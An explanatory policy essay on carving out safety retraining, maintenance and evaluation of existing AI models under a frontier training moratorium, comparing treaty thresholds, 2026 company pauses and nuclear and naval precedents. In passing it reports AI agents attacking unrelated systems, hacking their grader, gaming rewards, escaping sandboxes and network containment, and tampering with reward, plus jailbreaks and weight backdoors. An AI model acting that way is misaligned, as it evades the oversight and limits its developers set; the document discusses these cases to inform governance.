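# Permitted maintenance, safety retraining and evaluation of existing models under a frontier AI moratorium

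## What a training moratorium stops and why existing models still need work

A frontier AI moratorium is a binding halt, temporary or indefinite, on making more capable frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. The main proposals for a halt would leave existing models in use, and people would keep finding faults in them, such as a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions or a habit of lying about finished work that nobody noticed before release. Repairing these faults often takes more training, so a ban on all training would forbid those repairs. A loosely worded exemption for repairs, however, would let a company keep making its models more capable and call the work maintenance.

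*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a September 2026 bill put forward by US Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules for it, and would have the agency supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands. Removing a capability from a model usually requires training it further. The summary doesn't specify whether that training counts as the development that the pause forbids, and the penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

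### How developers make and run a frontier model

A language model is a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process called training finds these numbers, and Scher and colleagues point out that no one can then set them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Developers therefore often have to retrain a model to fix its behaviour, whereas they can fix ordinary software by editing its code.

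Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake costs a lot and a confident success almost nothing. The average error over a large body of text is the pretraining loss. (Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.) The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

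new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

After training on trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. It does not yet work well as an assistant, and may well answer a question with a list of further questions.

Post-training covers all later training that changes the weights. In fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request for help with a nerve agent followed by a refusal, and run the same kind of update on this much smaller set. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers use both methods to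 make models good at mathematics and software, and also for safety retraining, which is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, behave honestly or resist misuse.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, which doesn't change its weights. Developers usually put a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. With a scaffold, a model that only produces text can run a program, read the error message and try again. A better scaffold can make the system more capable without changing the weights.

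The usual measure of the computing involved is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. (FLOP per second is a chip's speed. Limits on training concern the total.) A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. For an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, that gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

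Real models have used similar amounts of training compute. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Fine-tuning the imaginary model on 100 million tokens of corrected behaviour would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the original run. Inference skips the correction step, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model has to generate every attempt before the grader can score it.

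The time needed to reach such totals depends on the speed of the hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as a reference, performs 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in around a week. Chips can perform more operations per second in lower-precision formats, so a compute count needs a rule for comparing formats. Scher and colleagues use either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

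How much work on existing models a moratorium stops depends on how it defines training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They class further training of any model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has its own ceiling. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described a looser moratorium that would indefinitely pause only the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would let companies continue to sell inference, close jailbreaks and backdoors, and make their models more reliable and secure.

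### Why existing models need work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Scher and colleagues cite several studies to show that jailbreaks are relatively easy to write, even against frontier models. A model that resisted every known jailbreak when a moratorium began would soon face new ones, because attackers would keep working. Developers can block some attacks by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, without changing its weights. But many filters are themselves small models that have to be trained, and a filter that looks for forbidden topics is little help when the problem is how a model behaves over a long task.

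Faults of that sort may appear only when a model is running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the grader that was evaluating their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with similar tendencies. He says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A moratorium would prevent a new model from giving rise to that more capable swarm, but somebody would still need permission to train these tendencies out of the models already in use.

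The software around a model needs upkeep too. The programs that serve a model to its users, and the scaffolds that let it open files, have security holes, and an attacker who exploits one might read private conversations or steal the weights. Most patches for these holes involve no training, so a ban on training would not affect them. But patching the surrounding code cannot remove a backdoor in the weights, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

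Developers also learn late what their models can do. Amodei wrote in June 2026 about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the discovery that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks and could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. A test result depends on what the testers thought to try and on elicitation, the effort they spent getting the model to show the most it can do. A year later, a new scaffold may bring out an ability that was in the weights all along. If a moratorium stopped testing along with training, regulators would be relying on outdated information about the models in use.

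Another reason to keep working on existing models is that a halt is supposed to buy time for alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that restraint on AI capabilities is hard to design partly because it has to leave room for this research. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating, but he calls current models an almost endless “gold mine of insight”. Researchers can learn some things by watching a model run, but to find out whether a training method fixes a fault, they have to train a model with it.

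Instead of retraining a dangerous model, an operator can switch it off or restrict it to customers it trusts. Neither option exists for models with openly released weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They expect many of these to have open weights by the time an agreement takes effect, and conclude that preventing people from using the open-weight ones is not feasible. Nobody can force a repair on downloaded copies either. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for models that a company still controls but cannot withdraw because too many people depend on them.

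### Why the exemption cannot be wide

The case for a narrow exemption rests on the update rule above, which moves the weights toward whatever the examples or the grader reward, regardless of the developer's reason for running it. This makes it difficult to exempt reliability improvements, which Hendrycks would allow. Suppose an agent has to get ten steps right in a row to finish a task. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes about 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰). At 99%, it finishes about 90%. A developer could truthfully describe that training as removing errors, but customers would have a far more capable agent.

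Security work is dual-use in the same way. A model that learns to avoid writing vulnerable code has to learn what vulnerable code looks like, which an attacker also wants to know. Even small repairs matter, because a small amount of post-training can add capability. A company under commercial pressure could also mix a few thousand refusal examples into a training run whose main effect was something other than safety, and an outsider who saw only the run's label could not tell.

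Scher and colleagues also name innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to their agreement, because there might be little warning. Existing models could help to find such methods. By Amodei's account, AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Scher and colleagues wrote the year before that AI able to substantially automate AI development would call for controls on inference as well as training, and their framework mostly lacks controls on inference. If Amodei is right, a moratorium that began now would start with models close to that capability, and a generous repair exemption would let developers apply the methods those models discovered.

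A rule that permits too little retraining also does harm. If developers face prison for a training run that might be illegal, but no penalty for leaving a flaw in place, they will not try to fix it.

### Who wants a halt

Scher and colleagues want a long moratorium, potentially lasting decades, because they think alignment is probably a difficult technical problem and that it is hard to be confident in any solution. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments would want years at the least to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that American voters want a pause on AI itself, and that targeting the chips is the way to get one. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a temporary pause with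 a permanent ban on superintelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

Others want a slower pace without a stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, wants AI development to slow down but calls stopping or pausing it “both infeasible and undesirable”. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes safe development is possible, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety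 experts object that his proposed legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supports pacing and says it does not mean stopping, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

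A third group rejects both. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects market forces and competition to push companies toward safe models, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has said that companies should “run as fast as they can” (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who spoke on the same panel as Hendrycks, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take “an exhaustive surveillance state”.

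Carlsmith offers a partial answer to Amodei on feasibility. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country whose rival is rushing has a strong argument for rushing too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back can be the better choice even without enforcement. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith grants that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do. Still, the example shows that a halt between rivals need not be inherently unstable, though whether each could check on the other is a separate question.

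The exemption has to cover more work in a longer halt. Developers could put off everything except urgent repairs for a few months, but not for decades, and a halt that long would also give the gains from permitted work time to add up. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a fixed allowance of FLOP would achieve what takes about 59,000 times as much computing at the start (3¹⁰). This is one reason they also want to restrict research into better training methods.

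A drafter can limit permitted work in three ways, separately or together. A compute limit caps the FLOP that a developer may use to retrain a model. A capability limit allows retraining as long as the new version does not score above the model's capability baseline, which is its recorded test results when the moratorium began. A purpose limit permits training only for listed aims, such as closing a jailbreak.

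## Where treaty drafts and the pauses of 2026 have drawn the line

Most written proposals for a halt rely on a cap on compute. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed of these and deals most directly with existing models. In the company pauses of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped particular kinds of work, usually for a few weeks, and neither announced a FLOP limit on the work that could continue.

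### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have an international technical body monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission and no report. The draft would also ban any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP on a model made before the agreement.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used to train the best models of August 2025, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. They describe all their numbers as best guesses. They would prefer to limit training by the finished model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

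The lower ceiling limits how much training a developer can add to an existing model. Many existing models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and if only the general limit applied, a developer could add almost another 10²⁴ FLOP to one of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using models with open weights, but think governments can stop large modifications to them. The ceiling covers any further training of an older model, so a company could not escape it by saying it was only finishing an interrupted pre-training run.

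The ceiling allows a lot of fine-tuning. For the imaginary model with 100 billion weights, 10²³ FLOP would cover about 170 billion tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹)), and monitoring would start at about 17 billion. The repair with 100 million tokens of corrected behaviour would use less than a hundredth of the compute that triggers monitoring. A company could therefore make most repairs of that kind without anyone outside it knowing. The same is true of most other fine-tuning, because these limits don't depend on a run's purpose. Large reinforcement learning runs are more likely to reach the ceiling.

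A good purpose would not excuse a run above the ceiling either. The draft's definitions presume that any AI development which breaks the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, and this would include a company that exceeded the ceiling while training a model to stop lying. The draft also limits runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A laboratory that invented a better way to train out deception could use it in smaller runs, unless the draft's separate ban on some research covered it, but would have to get it onto the list before using it in larger ones.

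The draft also counts self-play as a training run, along with any large search over training settings that updates the weights. Rewriting a model's system prompt, patching a scaffold or testing the model changes no parameters, so the training limits would not apply to them.

The treaty's two versions handle exceptions differently. In the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IV lets the treaty's agency exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The agency's Executive Council must approve an exemption by a two-thirds vote, and the Director-General must deem the work safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the agency's technical body grants exceptions without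 a Council vote, but the US and China, as the Council's first members, can each veto them. This makes an exception easier to get when nobody objects, but either country could block safety work that the other considers urgent.

Most safety evaluations would not need an exemption, because testers usually just run the model. An evaluation would need one if testers first had to train the model in a run large enough to cross a threshold, for example to remove its refusals and see what it could do for someone who had stolen the weights. The list of exemptions doesn't include safety retraining, though a catch-all for other activities that the Director-General deems safe could cover it.

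The requirements for starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are less clear. Scher and colleagues write in their summary that authorities must approve such runs, but their commentary describes only a duty to report them. Under *Article IV*, the agency receives a report before the run starts, with all the training code and a FLOP estimate, and gets supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. A company with a large repair to make could therefore wait a month or longer. The agency would also approve in advance small changes that the developer may make during the run, which would help when a first attempt at a repair goes wrong.

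### How the other proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

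| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limit on post-training | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | Banned above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licensed above 10¹⁷ |
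| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Banned above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licensed above 10¹⁸ |

The highest compute thresholds for banning training are a thousand times the lowest. Limits on computing speed reinforce the limits on total compute by slowing any run that would exceed them. A run at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take nearly four months.

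Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical compute threshold for post-training. Miotti and colleagues require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes. Their rule fits the purpose of a moratorium better than a FLOP count, and it would exempt repairs that add no capability. But someone has to predict whether a planned change will add capability, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can confidently make that prediction for a new model.

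If a rule has no separate limit on post-training, its effect on maintenance depends on whether it counts the compute a model has already used, and neither approach suits a maintenance exemption. Suppose the rule bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and a model took 2 × 10²⁵ to train. If the earlier compute counts, the model is already over the limit and even a tiny safety repair is illegal. If the count restarts with each run, a developer may train the model with up to another 10²⁵ FLOP, half the original amount, for any purpose.

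### A pause in which all compute goes to inference

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a short pause in which all compute goes to inference. Taken literally, this rules out safety retraining, because every update to the weights is training. Developers could still change a model's instructions, restrict who may use it, turn on filters they had already trained, and test it freely. But if testers found a backdoor in the weights, the developer could only try to block the trigger or withdraw the model until the pause ended.

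Such a pause would be comparatively easy to check. Scher and colleagues point out that training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can restrict a group of chips to inference. An exemption for repairs would make checking harder, though perhaps not by much. The 100-million-token repair would take roughly an hour on the cluster of sixteen H100s that reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week. A drafter could restrict nearly all chips to inference and set aside a small, closely watched cluster for safety retraining.

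A pause that stops training but allows all inference would also allow some preparation for new training. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task is inference, and so is scoring them when the grader is another model. A developer could spend the pause collecting successful attempts and train on them the day it ended. This might be tolerable in a pause of a few weeks, but a longer one would need a rule about what inference could be used for.

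### What OpenAI stopped in August and September

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by first pausing inference with frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

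On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties the company's safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Whether a given piece of training could continue therefore depended on where and how the company ran it.

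Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing model development at the Critical level. The pause was partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training runs, evaluations, and the Astra workloads that met the new security standard.

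OpenAI used the smaller runs to help decide whether to go ahead with the large one, by seeing how its models behaved, checking its safeguards and collecting more evidence of alignment. It named no test score or date that would end the hold, so an outsider could not have told whether it had met its own condition. But the arrangement suggests that a developer may need to do some training to find out whether more training is safe. The same would apply under a moratorium meant to end once alignment is well enough understood.

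In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first but still held it to the security requirements. A moratorium could do the same, since a safety experiment on a model that is good at hacking can go wrong in the same way as any other experiment. The work that resumed also needed more compute, as OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored.

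The September pause was wider. After an internal research model got around its network restrictions, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the running of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That description does not cover less capable models, or running the most capable ones without tools. The company planned to resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume “only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards”.

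Under these terms, if adversarial testing is a condition for restarting and some of it involves running the most capable models with tools, the company has to exempt that testing from its own pause. A law that suspended evaluations in the same words would need to state the exemption explicitly.

OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run with improvements to alignment instead. A fresh run may sometimes be the better repair, because the developer doesn't have to find and undo whatever the model learned in the first run. But under the treaty draft, a fresh run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, so the developer would have to patch the old model within the post-training ceiling or stop using it.

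### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic divided its reinforcement learning environments by risk. An environment is a task that the model practises on, together with the tools it can use and the grader that scores it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's wording.

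During those weeks Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or exploit an environment, and took care not to reward the model for evading it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic's restart condition is more definite than OpenAI's because each environment has to pass a check.

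Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It used the time to add real-time monitoring, review records of earlier tests and move the riskiest tests into stronger isolation. Both kinds of test were running again by 31 August, the outside ones under new rules for evaluators. For a short while, the company therefore had less new information about its unreleased models' cybersecurity abilities, which had caused the trouble. Such a gap is easier to accept for an unreleased model, which the developer can hold back, than for one that millions of people already use.

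In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each environment it fixed had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. The freeze applied to training material, and a moratorium could use similar reviews to control what goes into safety retraining.

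An Anthropic experiment supports the focus on environments. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, but the result suggests that a small number of bad environments can do a lot of damage, which a limit on total compute would not detect.

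Some repairs need no new training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it went back to an earlier copy of the weights, discarding three days of training. Any moratorium could allow that step. Anthropic then changed the environments and continued the run. A moratorium would have to specify whether that further training is allowed for a frontier model.

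On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay at the other end of the process, saying it would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The pre-training delay does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on existing models, so both safety retraining and post-training that adds capability could continue. The January date is easy to check but does not depend on what the company learns in the meantime. The 14-day wait restricts the use of a finished model, whereas the treaty limits on FLOP all apply during training.

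### Why a law could not simply copy the pauses

The two companies used the word "pause" for stopping pre-training in one case, reinforcement learning in others, and, in September, almost everything that OpenAI did with its most capable models and tools. Both also stopped some evaluations. They could use the terms loosely because they were instructing their own staff and could change the instructions the next day. A developer facing criminal penalties would need to know in advance whether a test or a repair was legal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

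The August pauses also applied mainly to models the companies had not yet released. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and Anthropic stopped running environments for pre-release models. A moratorium that used this wording would not limit the retraining of models already released, even if the retraining made them much more capable.

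## How nuclear, naval and missile agreements allowed upkeep

Governments have faced this drafting problem with weapons they agreed to stop improving but wanted to keep in working order. Warheads, battleships and missiles all need repairs, and a repair can also improve the weapon. Negotiators have tried to separate repair from improvement with limits on explosive energy, tonnage and percentage changes in weight.

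### Safety experiments during the 1958–61 test moratorium

The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November. By June 1959, designers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico suspected that some weapons already in service were unsafe. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) is the laboratory's own account of this period.

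A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In early bombs, designers could keep the explosive and the nuclear material wholly or partly apart, so that a fire or a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. This was difficult, and sometimes impossible, in the smaller "boosted" designs of the mid-1950s. Designers therefore wanted each weapon to be one-point safe, meaning it would give no nuclear yield if an accident set off the explosive at any single point. In June 1959 two designers reported that safety seemed to depend critically on which point was set off. Their finding raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems, and the military halted some production and severely restricted handling.

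Redesigning the weapons seemed to require the tests that the moratorium ruled out. Los Alamos proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which used the explosive with far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion needs. The first shot in a series contained too little for any nuclear reaction, and each later shot contained slightly more, until instruments detected a reaction that multiplied but could not sustain itself. Scientists could work out from this how safe the complete weapon was. The Atomic Energy Commission told President Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved, and on the last day of 1959 Los Alamos was told that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

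Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments between January 1960 and the Soviet return to testing in September 1961. The Livermore laboratory carried out fewer, in Nevada. Most released a hundredth of a pound or less, and the largest Los Alamos release was four-tenths of a pound.

According to Thorn and Westervelt, hydronuclear experiments contribute essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, because boosting begins only after a weapon has released a lot of fission energy. A one-pound limit could therefore allow experiments that reveal safety faults without helping anyone build a better bomb, whatever the experimenters intended. Retraining has no known threshold that separates safety work from capability gains in this way, because even a small fine-tuning run can add capability.

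No outsider could check the limit. Los Alamos buried the experiments 50 to 100 feet deep at a remote site, and the government kept a statement ready but did not plan to announce the work. The experiments went almost unnoticed outside the laboratory until George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, described them in a 1976 memoir. Nobody had discussed such small experiments when the moratorium began, so the United States decided alone, and in secret, what its promise allowed. A company that classified its own retraining as maintenance would be in much the same position.

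The exception also grew. After the first safety series, Los Alamos used the technique to collect better data on how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure. It needed the data for its safety predictions, but they are also useful for weapon calculations in general. The programme also restored some of the expertise the country needed to resume testing. In the late 1970s, during negotiations on a complete test ban, the Carter administration decided that permitted experiments could release energy equivalent to up to 100 pounds of TNT, 250 times the Los Alamos maximum.

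The programme had mixed success in getting weapons repaired. For one weapon, the safer design happened to have had a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so the laboratory could confidently modify the weapons in service. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the high explosive in one of these weapons went off, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely. For another weapon, the scientists could specify a safe design but had to wait for testing to resume before they could show that it would work. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. They wrote for a weapons laboratory, which had reasons to want testing, but the case of the second weapon supports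 their conclusion. It also suggests that AI developers should keep earlier, well-tested copies of a model's weights to fall back on.

### The zero-yield line and stockpile stewardship

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does not specify a permitted explosive yield in pounds. Its first article, which the Arms Control Association quotes, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define an explosion. The usual reading, that it permits no nuclear yield, comes from the negotiating record and a proposal President Clinton made in August 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* cites a more exact State Department reading, under which the treaty bans any test that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

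Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on one number. When an atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. If each fission causes k more on average, a single fission leads to this many in total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

With k at 0.9, the total is 10 fissions and the reaction dies out. With k at 1.1, there are nearly 14,000 fissions in the hundredth generation, and the number keeps growing until the material blows itself apart. A reaction with k above 1 is supercritical. A subcritical experiment may shock plutonium with high explosive, but it keeps k below 1, so it falls outside the ban even though some atoms split. By this standard, most of the Los Alamos experiments would have been legal, but the few that became slightly supercritical would have been banned, however little energy they released.

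The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. It keeps its warheads in service through a Stockpile Stewardship Program, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2015), aims to maintain confidence in their safety, security and reliability without such tests. Engineers take warheads apart to look for ageing and replace worn parts. Subcritical experiments give them data for computer simulations, which they can compare with the records of 1,054 earlier explosive tests. The budget line that funds the programme was about $8 billion in 2015. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) argues that a state cannot deploy a new design with full confidence that it works unless it tests it.

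Model capability has no known physical threshold of this kind. Test scores can rise gradually, and nobody has found a point where the effect of more training changes in kind, as a chain reaction does when k passes 1. The distinction between inference and training is sharp, but a rule against all training would also forbid safety retraining, as the all-inference pause would.

Stewardship is also an easier task than maintaining a model. A warhead must keep doing what it did in 1992, so engineers can aim to return it to a known condition. A model's weights do not decay, and restoring the original weights would bring back any faults that retraining had removed.

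The zero-yield limit is clear in physics but hard to verify from another country. The US State Department concluded that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield in the past, but could not confirm that it did so in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* describes the treaty's monitoring network as fully operational, yet very small explosions can go undetected. Detecting them may require instruments or inspectors at the site, which will not be available until 44 named states have ratified the treaty and it enters into force (Arms Control Association, 2025). A rival could also mistake a legal subcritical experiment for an illegal test.

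A country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which reduces the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for the warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with allegations that China is secretly testing in this way.

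Even the word "testing" has caused confusion. In autumn 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) reports that some people took this to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights. It also notes that the Department of Energy already tests the weapons all the time in other ways. A moratorium that merely allowed or forbade "testing" a model would likewise leave unclear whether testers could retrain it first.

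### Refitting battleships under the Washington Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed a rule on upkeep because it kept old ships in service. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, mainly battleships. With some exceptions, they would not start building replacements until November 1931. Meanwhile, aircraft and submarines would become more dangerous to the existing ships.

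The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed a navy to reconstruct these ships only to defend them against air and submarine attack. The permitted additions were deck armour to protect against bombs, and bulges or blisters, which are extra compartments on the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. These additions could not increase a ship's displacement, in effect its weight, by more than 3,000 tons. The navy could not alter the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns.

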